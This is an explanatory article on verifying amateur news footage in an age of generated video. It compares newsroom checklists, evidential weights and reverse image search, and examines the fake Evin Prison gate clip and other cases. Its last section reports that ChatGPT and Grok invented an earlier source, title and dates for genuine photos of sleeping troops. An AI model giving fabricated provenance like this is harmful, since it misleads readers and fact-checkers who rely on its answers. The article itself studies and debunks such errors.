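# Verifying amateur footage when images can be generated: newsroom methods, watermarks and content credentials compared

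## What newsrooms check in amateur footage

Amateur footage is photos or video of a news event from someone who is not working for a news organisation, such as a passer-by's phone clip or a recording from a shop's security camera. Verifying it means establishing what it shows, who made it, and where and when they did so. Newsrooms have been developing checks for this since the mid-2000s, mostly when the typical fake was an old clip with a new caption. AI models can now produce photorealistic video of scenes no camera recorded. Technology companies have responded with watermarks (signals, usually invisible, that a generating tool puts into what it makes) and content credentials (signed records of how a file came about), but newsrooms still rely mainly on the older checks.

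### From the London bombings to a checklist

News organisations used pictures from the public long before phones had cameras, including Abraham Zapruder's film of President Kennedy's assassination and George Holliday's video of police officers beating Rodney King. They developed a routine for handling such material in bulk much later. The Tow Center's *Amateur Footage* (2014), a Columbia University study by Claire Wardle, Sam Dubberley and Peter Brown, dates the BBC's first systematic appeal for the public's photos to the tsunami of December 2004. The turning point came on 7 July 2005, when bombers attacked three London Underground trains and a bus.

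By the morning of the 7/7 bombings, a pilot team at the BBC had spent one week collecting amateur footage, known in the trade as "user-generated content". The team had four people, according to Nieman Reports' *Citizen Journalism and the BBC*. While the BBC and its competitors were reporting a power surge on the Underground, the team was receiving material from the audience that showed something very different. One of the first photos came from Alexander Chadwick. Before the BBC broadcast it, the team examined it closely and contacted Chadwick to go over what he had seen, the BBC editor Trushar Barot recounts in *Verifying Images*. To make sure that nobody had doctored a photo of the wrecked bus, the BBC compared its landmarks with those in shots that its own crews had taken from the rear, the Taipei Times (2005) reported. By evening the BBC had several hundred images and videos and several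 thousand emails, Matthew Eltringham of the BBC recalled in *Looking back on the 7/7 bombings and the birth of user-generated content*.

Other newsrooms followed as events forced them to. Mark Little was a foreign correspondent for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, which did not send him to Tehran during the Iranian protests of June 2009. He found he could follow the story on Twitter and YouTube but struggled to know what to trust. He left RTÉ and founded Storyful, an agency that finds and checks social media footage for other newsrooms. The practice became mainstream with the Arab Spring of 2011, and newsrooms could not avoid it when covering the war in Syria. The Tow Center researchers counted 2,115 uses of amateur footage in three weeks of television output, and 842 of them concerned Syria.

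The European Journalism Centre gathered the methods into the *Verification Handbook* in 2014. *A Guide to Verifying Digital Content in Emergencies*, an excerpt from the handbook published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network, advises starting from the assumption that the content is inaccurate or has been copied, cut up or reposted in a different context.

Newsrooms varied a lot in how carefully they made these checks. For the Tow Center study, researchers coded 1,164 hours of television and 2,254 web pages from eight international broadcasters, and interviewed 64 people at 38 organisations. The broadcasters had failed to label 72 percent of the amateur footage as amateur. Many newsrooms took all of their amateur footage from news agencies, and some did not realise they were using any. An agency's mistake could therefore reach many screens without anyone at the newsrooms that received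 the clip having examined it.

### The five questions

The best-known form of the checklist comes from First Draft (2017), a non-profit that trained journalists in verification. It has five questions, each answered on a scale from no to yes. The table gives a weak and a strong answer to each question in the video version. Metadata here means the information a camera writes into a file, such as the time and the device.

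| Question | A weak answer | A strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the original? | A keyword search turns up earlier versions | The source sent it directly, and a journalist has spoken to them |
| Who made it? | It came from an anonymous email address or chat number | The source's answers agree with weather reports, the device and their own traces online |
| Where? | The picture holds too few visual clues | Landscape and landmarks match a map closely enough to give coordinates |
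| When? | The sender is anonymous and the file has no metadata | Weather and shadows agree with the date, time and place that the source gave |
| Why? | Nobody knows who filmed it, so nobody knows the motive | The source has explained the circumstances |

First Draft coloured the scale like a traffic light because full confidence on every point is rare. Its handbook, *Verifying Online Information*, puts provenance first, meaning where a file came from and what people have done to it since. The order matters because a journalist looking at a re-upload may establish the wrong person, date and place, even when working carefully.

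What newsrooms check in amateur footage has barely changed. In *Can you trust that clip?*, Storyful's editor-in-chief, James Law, tells Pachal that Storyful checks the date, location and source, and insists on getting the raw file. Henk van Ess, a specialist in investigations from public material, also starts with provenance, time and location, according to a guide from the journalism institute Poynter (2026). He then asks whether people move naturally and whether reflections and shadows look right.

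### Old clips, crude edits and a premise about cost

Most of the fakes that this checklist caught were recycled footage, meaning genuine footage of one event presented as another. During Hurricane Sandy in 2012, a photo spread on Twitter of three soldiers standing guard in the storm at the Tomb of the Unknown Soldier. Barot notes that the photo was real but a month old. The natural tool for catching this is a reverse image search, which finds matching or similar pictures online. It also helps with crude edits. First Draft (2017) warns in its photo guide that search results with some identical features may point to a composite, a picture assembled from parts of others.

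Some fakes were synthetic even then. Reuters' *Leveraging User Generated Content for Success* records that during a border conflict between India and Pakistan in 2020, many people shared a video that appeared to show a military strike but was a clip from the computer game Arma 2. The fake took little effort because the game already existed, but making it match a particular hillside on that border would have been harder.

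All these fakes borrowed from something investigators could find. To pass every check, a hoaxer would have needed a new clip with no earlier copies, a background that matched a real street, and the right weather and light for the day. They would have had to stage the scene on location or pay for visual effects while the story was still news. Hardly anyone would bother, so a newsroom that had matched a clip to a map could reasonably treat it as real. Three staff members of WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video, state this assumption as "If you can locate it, it is more likely to be real" in the Reuters Institute's *AI is undermining OSINT’s core assumptions. Here’s how journalists should adapt* (OSINT is investigation from publicly available material).

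Newsroom checks on amateur footage have always assumed that a fake good enough to pass would take too much effort to make. The BBC relied on this assumption in 2005 when it checked the bus photo by matching landmarks. Matching landmarks are evidence against doctoring only if the doctoring would have changed them, so a photo with an altered bus and an untouched street would have passed.

### What kinds of generated media turn up

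Generated media are images, video or sound that an AI model has made wholly or in part. How much of the picture started out real matters a great deal for verification.

A wholly generated scene shows something that never happened. The Poynter guide describes using OpenAI's Sora, which the company has since shut down, to make a realistic doorbell-camera video of a masked assailant in a few minutes. This was shortly after genuine doorbell footage of a masked, armed suspect had become national news in the United States. A search can't find an earlier copy of a scene like this, because there isn't one. If the scene shows an anonymous porch, there isn't much to look up on a map either.

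Image-to-video generation makes a moving scene from a single still picture. If the picture is a real photograph, the buildings, signs and skyline in the first frame are real too, but the model must generate whatever lies outside the photo and may get it wrong. *CityRAG* (Chou, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), a paper on generating video of real streets, started from an image taken on Westminster Bridge in London and turned the virtual camera left, towards Big Ben and the Houses of Parliament. Google's Veo, working from the image alone, generated something else in their place. Comparing the surroundings with the real location only exposes fakes whose camera moves, because a clip in the style of a fixed security camera never has to show anything outside the original photo.

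Inpainting replaces one region of a real image or video with generated content and leaves the rest unchanged. According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, Seedance 2.0, from the Chinese company ByteDance, can modify chosen regions, characters or actions in an existing video and add footage before or after it. A Minnesota Star Tribune journalist quoted by Poynter said the US Department of Homeland Security had used AI to alter a photo of an arrest in Minneapolis so that the woman being arrested appeared to be crying. The place, the agents and the arrest were real, so geolocation (finding where footage was shot by matching it with maps, satellite images and other pictures) would have confirmed the location without revealing the alteration.

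### What video models can do in late 2026

Google released Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash on 5 November 2026. Oberoi (2026) reports in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* that it makes clips of three to 15 seconds with natural-sounding speech, and that users can change a clip turn by turn without starting over. They can also extend it, or supply a first and a last frame and have the model generate the motion between them. If both frames are real photos of one street, the clip begins and ends with real buildings. Some of these features are available to free users. Developers pay $0.07 per second at 720p, according to gen-ai.news' *Google Releases Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (2026), so a 15-second clip costs about a dollar. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 can generate 30 seconds in one pass, according to Build Fast with AI.

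Generated video's accuracy about real places weakens the old premise more than its price or length does, and CityRAG is the relevant example. Chou and colleagues at Google, Cornell and Stanford collected 5.5 million Street View panoramas from ten cities. They trained an existing image-to-video model on pairs of drives that Google's cars had made along the same stretch of road at different times. The model learned to separate what stays the same (buildings, roads) from what changes (weather, light, traffic). To make a video, a user supplies a starting image, its location on the map and a route. The system fetches Street View frames along the route and generates a drive or walk, lasting minutes, past the real buildings, in the weather of the starting image and with its cars and pedestrians set in motion. The researchers saw no drop in visual quality in London and São Paulo, which were not in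 the training data.

A hoaxer can't use the system to reproduce every real street, because it needs Street View imagery along the route. Without a usable match, it goes back to generating plausible surroundings. The streets that matter most in war reporting often have no Street View imagery.

Consumer tools are moving in the same direction, though their output is rougher. In May 2026 Google connected Project Genie, which generates scenes that a user can move through, to Street View, so that the generated worlds start from real places (Google, *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*). The Decoder's *Google pairs its Genie world model with Street View* found soft textures and unstable geometry in the examples. The feature then covered only US locations and was available only to subscribers paying $200 a month. A newer model, Genie 4, opened to the same tier of subscribers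 on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*).

WITNESS, which ran some of its tests in October 2025, wrote in the Reuters Institute article that video models generally could not yet recreate a real location well enough to survive rigorous scrutiny, and that this was unlikely to last. Six months later CityRAG had removed much of that limit, at least in a research setting and for streets with good coverage. The limit never really applied to image-to-video and inpainting, because the source material already shows the real location.

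### Three claims that "verified" can cover

A newsroom that calls a clip verified may be making any of these claims:

- The event happened.
- The clip matches the place and time of the event.
- A camera recorded this clip there and then.

Old checklists do, to some extent, treat whether an event happened as a separate question from whether a clip of it is genuine. Before any of its five questions, First Draft tells journalists to ask whether the content relates to a real event. In its example, a video of long lines at Chicago's O'Hare airport, the first step is to find out whether anyone is reporting problems there. But the checklists hardly distinguish footage that matches a place from footage recorded there. When it was hard to fake new footage of a real place, a match was more or less enough to show that the footage was recorded there.

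Reuters describes how it verified a video of a mudslide that appeared online after the magnitude 7.6 earthquake in Japan's Ishikawa Prefecture. The US Geological Survey had confirmed the earthquake, and a satellite image from the next day showed the mudslide, so there was evidence of the event independent of the video. Reuters' staff matched the buildings, trees, fencing and hills in the video to Street View. They also spoke to the person who had filmed it and obtained the original file, whose metadata gave coordinates for the spot. Only the conversation and the file bear directly on whether a camera was there, and Reuters concedes that people can alter metadata. The other evidence would fit a good generated clip of a real mudslide almost as well as genuine footage.

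Experts can agree that an event happened and still disagree about whether a video of it is genuine, as a case from Iran shows. On 15 June 2025 Iranian state media circulated a video, apparently filmed off a security monitor, of an Israeli strike on a street in Tajrish, in the north of Tehran. Fact-checkers and forensics experts declared it genuine. Some of them had geolocated the buildings and compared the video with other verified footage, and one investigator worked out the coordinates of two strikes. But detection specialists whom WITNESS consulted saw blurring around parts of the frame that could suggest inpainting, and thought the blast moved the motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally. The Reuters Institute article leaves the case unresolved, though nobody in it disputes that the strikes took place.

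The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Coordinates and other footage are good evidence that bombs fell on that street and that the clip shows that street. They are weak evidence of whether somebody altered part of the picture, which is what the specialists were examining. The specialists' evidence isn't strong either, since filming a monitor blurs and distorts a picture even without AI.

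How much the gap matters depends on what the newsroom uses the clip to establish. If ten other recordings show the same strike, broadcasting a tampered one is embarrassing, but the report of the strike is still true. If the clip is the only source for a detail, such as who was standing in the street, that detail is only as reliable as the claim that a camera recorded it.

### How much a passed check is worth

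"It passed geolocation" gives no idea of how far a check should move anyone's opinion. For that it helps to ask how often a fake would pass as well. The evidential weight of a test result is how much likelier that result is for genuine footage than for fake footage:

evidential weight = (share of genuine clips that give the result) ÷ (share of fakes that give the result)

A weight of 1 means the result is equally likely whether or not the clip is genuine, so it provides no evidence. A journalist who can estimate, before the check, the odds that a clip is genuine can multiply those odds by the weight to get the odds afterwards.

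The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose investigators can match 95% of genuine clips to the claimed place, and the other 5% are too dark or show too little. Most fakes are recycled footage from somewhere else, and only 2% of fakes match. A genuine clip is then 47.5 times as likely to match as a fake (95 ÷ 2). Out of 500 genuine clips and 500 fakes, 475 genuine clips and 10 fakes would match, so a clip that matches has about a 98% chance of being genuine.

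If hoaxers switch to animating real photos of the right street, so that 60% of fakes match, the weight of a match drops to 95 ÷ 60, or about 1.6, even though genuine footage and the investigators' skill haven't changed. Of the same thousand clips, 475 genuine ones and 300 fakes pass, so a passing clip has only about a 61% chance of being genuine, compared with 50% before the location check.

In this example, a failed geolocation match is still a decent reason to reject a clip, even though a successful match has become a poor reason to accept one. With the recycled fakes, 5% of genuine clips and 98% of fakes failed, so a fake was nearly 20 times as likely to fail as a genuine clip. With the new fakes, the figures are 5% and 40%, so a fake is still eight times as likely to fail.

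First Draft's traffic-light ratings show how much a newsroom has found out about a video, but not how easily a fake would have produced the same findings. Finding no other versions online ranks above finding earlier ones, which makes sense for catching recycled footage, but a newly generated video has no earlier versions either.

The weights of several checks can be multiplied together only if the checks can fail independently. With a recycled clip they mostly can, since the street might look right while the weather is wrong for the day. But if a fake is made from a real photo of the street on the right afternoon, its buildings, shadows and weather all come from that photo, so the three checks effectively count as one.

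## A false video of a real attack: Evin Prison, June 2025

Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran on 23 June 2025, towards the end of a twelve-day war with Iran. Evin holds many of Iran's political prisoners. Before the bombing ended, a six-second black-and-white video appeared on X that looked like security camera footage of the prison gate blowing up. Israel's foreign minister shared it. Major news organisations ran it, then withdrew it within days as a probable fake. However, the video depicted a gate that exists at the prison, and the real strikes did wreck it.

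### The timeline

Press accounts are vague about when the clip appeared. CBS News' *AI-generated videos are fueling falsehoods about Iran-Israel conflict, researchers say* puts it within minutes of the attack, while *Iran-Israel AI War Propaganda Is a Warning to the World* (Alimardani and Gregory, 2025) puts it within an hour. Neither account narrows down the time much, because the attack itself lasted an hour.

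The Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto unit that investigates digital threats, published a precise timeline in *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Scott and colleagues, 2025). It combines the time stamps of posts on X with the strike times in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2025). Human Rights Watch worked out those times from satellite images, heat data, informed sources and the first posts online. The last two rows below also come from Human Rights Watch.

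| Tehran time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:17 | The strikes begin |
| 11:52 | An account in a network that the Citizen Lab later exposed posts about an explosion at Evin |
| 12:05 | Another account in the network posts the clip of the gate |
| 12:06 | The first organic video of the aftermath appears on X |
| 12:18 | The strikes end |
| 12:36 | The network starts telling people in Tehran to go to Evin and free the prisoners |
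| About 13:05 | Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, shares the clip |
| 13:21 | Israel's defence minister confirms the attack on the prison |
| 15:01 | A genuine video of the wrecked main entrance goes online |

The clip therefore appeared 48 minutes after the first strike and 13 minutes before the last. Human Rights Watch identified eight apparent impact sites across the compound, and the timeline doesn't establish when the bomb at the gate fell. An editor looking for footage of the gate early that afternoon may have found little else.

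### Why it was easy to believe

Sa'ar posted the clip with a message saying that Israel had warned Iran to stop targeting civilians. The message ended "Viva la libertad, carajo!" ("Long live freedom, damn it!"). According to DW's *Fact check* (2025), outlets including the New York Times, the BBC and the German broadcaster ARD used or referred to the clip. The Independent's *Israel strikes Iran's notorious Evin prison and blows door off its hinges* presented the clip as the moment of the strike.

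A journalist who tried to geolocate the clip would have succeeded. Taouk and Hair (2025), writing for the Australian broadcaster ABC, pointed out that anyone can find the gate on Google Street View, and that this made the video harder to check. A clip made by animating a photo of the gate would match the location just as real footage would, so the match is not evidence either way.

Both governments confirmed that the attack was real, and other videos, which investigators could geolocate, showed smoke around the prison. DW thinks this is why so many users and news outlets fell for the clip. But a hoaxer would choose a real attack to illustrate, so confirming the attack does very little to show whether a clip of it is genuine.

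Sa'ar's post probably did the most damage. He belonged to the government that had ordered the strike, so he could credibly confirm that Israel had bombed the prison, but his word did little to authenticate the video. The footage supposedly came from a security camera at the prison, and an Israeli minister had no obvious way to get it. It had also been on X for an hour when he shared it. He had not retracted the post when Fittarelli and colleagues published their findings in October.

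This evidence supported the claims that the attack happened and that the clip matched the place, but it didn't show that a camera had recorded the explosion. Two questions on the old checklist, about the original and who made it, do bear on that, and the clip had come from an account with no identifiable person behind it. If newsrooms had taken both questions seriously, they would have held the clip back without needing to know about AI.

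### What gave it away

The best evidence against the clip is a photograph. In May 2023 the Persian service of Voice of America illustrated an article with a picture of the prison entrance, apparently taken from an X post that January. The first frame of the video matches part of that picture down to small details, including missing tiles to the left of the entrance and bare shrubs at the lower right. (Alimardani and Gregory date the source article to 2021. The fact-checkers say 2023, and the argument works with either.)

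Any two pictures of the same gate will look alike, so only a closer match counts as evidence. If the video were genuine, the security camera would have to have stood where the photographer once stood, and the same twigs would have to have stayed in place for more than two years, which would be an extraordinary coincidence. The match is what one would expect if somebody used the photo as the video's first frame. This is by far the strongest evidence from any of the checks on the clip.

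The shrubs in the video have no leaves, although the attack took place in June. DW compared the video with other pictures, which in effect tested whether the shrubs had simply died. Summer photos from earlier years show the shrubs with dense foliage, and news agency pictures of the damage after the attack show trees and bushes with dense foliage too. This check on the season, which did not involve AI detection, was enough to show that the scene was not Evin in June 2025.

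Other oddities are less convincing. Taouk and Hair noticed that the straight lines of a door wobble after the explosion, and that the label in the corner reads "CAMERA 07" in English, although most people in Iran speak Farsi. The label is weak evidence, since many security systems have English menus wherever they are installed. Experts who spoke to CBS News pointed to an incorrect sign above the door and to inconsistencies in the explosion.

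Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, examined the clip with colleagues at GetReal, a detection company he co-founded. He told Taouk and Hair that the quality was too poor for "proper analysis using forensics or our models". He still thought it more likely that somebody had fed the 2023 photo into an image-to-video generator, but he based this mainly on the photo itself and some leafless shrubs.

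The investigators were also lucky that whoever made the clip used a winter photo that was already online. DW noted that the switch to black and white and the poor image quality made a reverse image search harder. If the clip had been made from an unpublished photo taken in June, the investigators would have had neither the source match nor the seasonal clue, and little evidence beyond a wobbling door and a doubtful sign.

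### From "likely" to "AI-generated"

The published verdicts differ in certainty. In its correction, The New York Times wrote that the clip "appears to have been digitally manipulated". DW called it a likely fake, most probably made with AI. Alimardani and Gregory of WITNESS also wrote "likely", a month after the attack. They had a second opinion from the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, a group of forensics experts that WITNESS convenes to examine suspect media. The BBC's Persian service called the clip "fabricated", although the BBC was among the broadcasters that had used it.

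Fittarelli and colleagues call the clip "AI-generated" throughout, without qualification. Their general methods include detection software and a search for visual flaws, but they report no test result for this clip and instead cite the BBC's Persian service. By October the wording had become much firmer than the public evidence of how the video was made justified.

The photo is much stronger evidence that the clip was fabricated than that it was AI-generated. Given the match and the shrubs, it is very hard to see how the clip could be genuine, but a visual effects artist could also have animated the photo. The wobbling lines make an AI generator the better guess, and Farid's "more likely" still seems about right for the claim that AI was used.

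### Who was behind it

Researchers at Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub had spotted a set of suspicious X accounts, including the one that posted the clip at 12:05, and passed them to the Citizen Lab. Fittarelli and colleagues extended the set to more than 50 and named the network PRISONBREAK. Its operators created the accounts in 2023 but made 99.5 percent of their posts after January 2025. They registered about half the accounts with the same obscure email domain and posted mostly from X's desktop version, roughly during Middle Eastern office hours. These patterns are strong evidence that a professional team was posing as ordinary Iranians.

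Within half an hour of the network posting the clip, its other accounts were claiming to have heard the explosions. They then told people in Tehran that the area was safe and that they should go and free the prisoners. Most of these posts reached almost nobody, though one with a second, professionally edited video had 46,000 views. The network later put the clip of the gate into a fake BBC Persian news summary, which could have made viewers think the BBC still vouched for it.

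Fittarelli and colleagues think an Israeli government agency, or a contractor working closely with one, most likely ran the accounts. They give a US agency a medium-high likelihood and any other government a low one, but say they can't attribute the operation conclusively. Much of their case depends on timing. They argue that the operators probably knew about the strike beforehand, since they had a video ready while it was still going on.

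The timing of the clip doesn't by itself show that the operators knew about the strike in advance. They had 48 minutes from the first strike, and animating a photo takes only a few minutes. Fittarelli and colleagues concede that a professional group could conceivably have done this without advance notice. They also list "prior knowledge" and "synchronized timing" separately in their table of evidence, although they infer the first largely from the second. The edited follow-up video, which appeared less than an hour after the bombing ended, is better evidence of preparation.

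Posts from before the attack would be even stronger evidence. In *Israel and Iran Usher in New Era of Psychological Warfare*, a New York Times report, Myers, Odenheimer and Solomon write that posts foreshadowed the bombing in the hours before it. They say researchers consider the posts and the video an Israeli ruse. But the earliest post about an explosion at Evin that Fittarelli and colleagues found from the network was made at 11:52, 35 minutes into the strikes.

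The X account may not have been the first to publish the clip, either. GetReal traced the earliest version it could find to a Telegram channel called "Iran Human Rights Society", whose post urged people to help the prisoners. Taouk and Hair, who reported this, don't give the time of the post. If it went up before 12:05, the X account may have copied the clip from a channel that nobody has publicly tied to the network. In that case, the network's possession of the clip would be weaker evidence of who made it.

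### The Borhan Street clip

The disputed video of the strike in Tajrish eight days earlier, which WITNESS staff call the Borhan Street clip, leaves more room for doubt. It apparently came from a street surveillance camera. *New Tehran blast video emphasizes Israeli war's civilian toll* (Sinaiee, 2025) describes 12 seconds of footage in which one blast hits a building and, about a second later, another throws cars into the air at a busy intersection.

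WITNESS staff say the footage circulated on 15 June, but they seem to have confused this with the date of the strike. Iranian state television aired the footage on 3 July, according to The New Arab's *Iran says video of Tehran strike proves Israeli 'war crime'* (2025), and Sinaiee says it was released on social media the same day. It is almost certainly the same clip, because the details WITNESS describes, including two strikes, motorcycles and people crossing the road, fit the July footage.

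BBC Persian's *What do we see in the new video of the Israeli attack* (2025) confirmed the video as authentic. Its journalists compared it with pictures published on the day of the attack and pictures of the repairs a few days later. Factnameh, an Iranian fact-checking site, also judged it genuine after comparing it with other images. However, the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force found signs of generative AI with some of its detection tools. Alimardani and Gregory report that Farid, who had doubted the Evin clip, found no conclusive sign of fakery in this one.

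The clip's release date weakens the BBC's comparison. Within minutes of the strike, a forger would have had to guess where the crater was and which buildings were damaged. By 3 July, pictures of the aftermath had been online for days, and a forger could have worked from them. The comparison still rules out a careless fake or an old clip from elsewhere, but it does much less to rule out a careful fake.

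The technical evidence against the clip has weaknesses beyond the distortion from filming a monitor. The recording had no metadata, and many detectors are built to analyse faces and do badly on explosions, according to Wojciak and anlen (2025) of WITNESS, in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*. BBC Persian noted that a journalist, Mehdi Arafati, later published a better copy. Testing that copy might show whether the blurring came from the monitor or from editing. But Wojciak and anlen reported no verdict when they returned to the case in December 2025.

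The footage is more likely to be genuine than fake. Iranian state media could plausibly have obtained footage from a city camera, and none of the doubters has produced a source picture like the one that exposed the Evin clip. But this does not establish that every part of the frame is as the camera recorded it.

Confirming that the attacks happened could not confirm the details in either clip. The Evin clip made the attack look like a clean, precise strike on a prison gate. But Iran says the strikes killed at least 80 people, and Human Rights Watch found that they destroyed the visitors' building beside the gate during visiting hours. At Tajrish, the crater and the flooding from a broken water main are evidence that a bomb landed in the street, whether or not the clip is real. A munitions expert told BBC Persian that two almost simultaneous explosions suggested at least one bomb had landed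 where Israel intended, but that inference may rest on the clip alone.

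## Tracing a clip to its first copy and to the person who filmed it

Someone discredited the Evin clip by finding the 2023 photo it was based on. Newsrooms usually start with this kind of search for earlier copies because it takes minutes and can settle a case by itself. They then try to reach the person who filmed the clip.

### How the search works

Reverse image search takes still pictures, so a journalist with a video first has to extract frames from it. *Online Multimedia Verification with Computational Tools and OSINT* (Khan, Furuly and colleagues, 2023) describes the routine at Faktisk Verifiserbar, a team that Norwegian media companies set up in 2022 to check footage from the war in Ukraine. The team's journalists extract frames with the browser plug-in InVID-WeVerify, or step through the video in an ordinary player, and upload the frames to Google, Bing, Yandex or TinEye.

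The search engine turns the uploaded frame into a list of numbers that summarises its shapes, colours and textures, then looks for similar lists among those it has already computed for pictures on the web. Resizing or recompressing a picture hardly changes the numbers, but cropping, mirroring or filtering it can change them enough that the engine misses a match. The engine also can't match a picture it has never indexed, and for an online video it may have indexed only the thumbnail. Trying several frames on several engines therefore gives a better chance of finding a match.

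GIJN's checklist suggests searching video platforms for place names and acronyms, then using the date filter to find the earliest results. Searching for a face can also help find an earlier copy. In August 2022, a video of a weeping soldier circulated as footage of a Russian under fire near Kherson. Faktisk Verifiserbar used PimEyes, a search engine for faces, and reverse image searches to find that a Kazakh television channel had published the same video in 2019.

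The footage must have existed by the date of the oldest copy, but it could be much older. This only holds if the date comes from the platform's own record of the upload, because a date in a caption is itself an unverified claim.

### Houla, 2012

On 27 May 2012 the BBC News website illustrated a report on a massacre in the Syrian town of Houla with a photo of a child jumping over a row of shrouded bodies. Marco Di Lauro, a Getty Images photographer, had taken it in Iraq in 2003. He told the Daily Telegraph, in remarks quoted by Poynter (2012), that he nearly fell off his chair when he came home at three in the morning and opened the BBC's page. The photo stayed up for about 90 minutes, until users alerted the BBC.

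After finding the photo on Twitter, the BBC's staff tracked down the person who seemed to have posted it first and spoke to them, according to Nieman Reports' *Truth in the Age of Social Media*. In *Houla massacre picture mistake* (2012), Chris Hamilton, then the BBC's social media editor, wrote that they had obtained "some information pointing to its veracity". They published the photo with a disclaimer that the BBC could not independently verify it. Few readers or commentators accepted the disclaimer as an excuse.

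The BBC had done its source check on someone who was not the photo's source. Hamilton called this person the "original distributor", and someone who distributes a photo may know only what the last person told them and repeat it in good faith.

Hamilton conceded that his staff should have made more checks, but it is unclear from either account whether anyone ran a reverse image search. The team knew how to do one. A year earlier, Trushar Barot had used TinEye to expose a supposed picture of Osama bin Laden's corpse by finding the photo of another dead man onto which somebody had grafted bin Laden's features. A search would probably have prevented the mistake, because search engines are more likely to hold a nine-year-old photo by an agency photographer than most pictures from a war.

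### What an earlier copy proves

If a clip was online before the event, it doesn't show the event. In July 2026 people shared a video as footage of migrants entering Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast, on 30 July. The fact-checking site Lead Stories found that the video had been on Facebook since at least 5 July, with a caption that mentioned neither Spain nor Morocco (*Video PREDATES July 30, 2026, Migrants Entering Ceuta, Spain*, 2026). Lead Stories had also published an AI analysis of the clip, which it later removed because the results were unreliable. The removal didn't change the verdict, because the earlier posting date disproved the claim whether the clip was filmed or generated.

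A newsroom that checks only whether AI made a picture can still publish a false story. In November 2025, during the border dispute between Thailand and Cambodia, social media users shared night-vision pictures that supposedly showed Thai soldiers planting homemade bombs near the border. Kayleen Devlin of BBC Verify ran the pictures through a tool for detecting fake images and found no sign of tampering. The pictures were real, but one came from a video filmed in Israel and uploaded to the picture library iStock in 2019, and the other came from a stock-video site in 2021.

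Devlin's reverse image search had first led to a Facebook post from that same week, which also made the false claim. Anyone who stopped there would have mistaken a recent repost for the original.

People now recycle generated clips as well as real ones. On 26 September 2026 a TikTok account posted a clip that it said showed the eye of Hurricane Polo from an aircraft window. Lead Stories traced the clip to an Instagram account called earthimpacts25, which had posted it on 26 October 2025, eleven months before the storm. The Instagram account was labelled "AI-generated profile" and linked to the software it used. The clip's hashtags included both #realstorm and #madewithai.

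*AI videos, old storm footage mislabelled as 'Hurricane Melissa' online*, a check by the Australian news agency AAP, traced a fake aerial view of Hurricane Melissa, from October 2025, to a video that an account with nearly the same name, earthimpacts, had posted on TikTok with an AI label. The same person probably runs both accounts. That person seems to make storm videos openly, and other people remove the label and present the videos as footage of real storms.

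Lead Stories had less evidence to work with when it checked a clip of a huge wave engulfing a ship. An X account posted the clip on 5 October 2026 with a joke about crossing the ocean with medieval technology. Lead Stories searched for a still from the clip with Google Lens and found a copy that an Instagram account had posted on 14 March with an AI label. The earlier date didn't disprove the X post, which gave no ship or date. The AI label was useful, but it was probably second-hand. According to the Instagram caption, the clip had already drawn 8.9 million views within a day, so it had apparently been circulating before that account posted it. Lead Stories says the creator remains unknown.

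The label on the Polo clip is therefore better evidence than the one on the ship clip, because it came from an account that apparently made the video. The ship clip's label came from an Instagram account that posts about AI and may only have assumed that the clip was generated. That label is probably right, though, because two detectors (programs that estimate from the pixels whether AI made something) also classified the clip as AI-generated, and one identified ByteDance's Seedance 2 as the likely generator.

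### When the search finds nothing

Finding no older copy of a clip used to be mildly reassuring. How reassuring it is depends on what share of fakes are recycled footage. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a search finds the older copy of nine in ten recycled clips. A search for genuine new footage always comes back empty, because no copy exists from before the event.

- If 90% of fakes are recycled, the search catches 81% of all fakes and comes back empty for 19%. An empty result is then about 5.3 times as likely for a genuine clip as for a fake (100 ÷ 19).
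- If 30% of fakes are recycled and the rest are new, the search comes back empty for 73% of fakes. The weight of an empty result falls to about 1.4 (100 ÷ 73).

If hoaxers switch to new material, finding no earlier copy of a clip may no longer be reassuring. But a match from before the event still shows that the clip is not of that event, as long as the journalist makes sure the match is the same footage rather than a similar scene.

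Storyful's *AI can now fake the videos we trust most* describes how the agency fed real breaking-news headlines to a recent video model and within seconds got clips that resembled eyewitness footage. After floods struck Nepal and Tibet on 26 August 2026, a fake flood video was on X by the next day. Lead Stories argued that the video was fake, citing a detector's score and visible flaws such as oversized motorcycles.

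Search engines are also slow to index images of breaking news. Khan and colleagues report that the engines typically return the right images only about two days after an event, while Faktisk Verifiserbar finished 59 of its 81 cases in one day. The delay matters little for a clip that is years old, because its earlier copies are already indexed. It matters more when a journalist is looking for the first upload of a new clip, or when a hoaxer has animated a photo posted that morning.

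Finding no earlier copy is strong evidence only when somebody has named the place where that copy should be. In June 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, posted two photos of National Guard troops sleeping on a floor in Los Angeles. X users replied that the photos came from the evacuation of Kabul in 2021 and that a US military picture library had published them that August. For the PolitiFact fact-check *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops*, Tuquero (2025) searched that library for the dates in question and found neither photo. Reverse image searches showed nothing from before 9 June, the day the San Francisco Chronicle published the photos. If the Kabul story had been true, at least one of these searches should have found an earlier copy.

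### When a chatbot does the searching

The Kabul story came from chatbots. One user posted a screenshot of ChatGPT's analysis, which listed a title for the photos, "Afghanistan Evacuation (image 1 of 3)", along with capture and publication dates. Grok, the chatbot on X, also linked the photos to Afghanistan. An invented earlier copy can do a lot of damage because a genuine one is so decisive, and the title and dates here are the kind of detail that makes people stop checking.

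An ordinary reverse image search returns links that a journalist can open to check whether the picture is there and when it appeared, while a chatbot or AI summary returns a paragraph. Google Lens now provides both links and an AI overview, which is a generated summary of the results. Lead Stories used Lens to find the March copy of the ship clip, but the AI overview has a poor record with breaking news.

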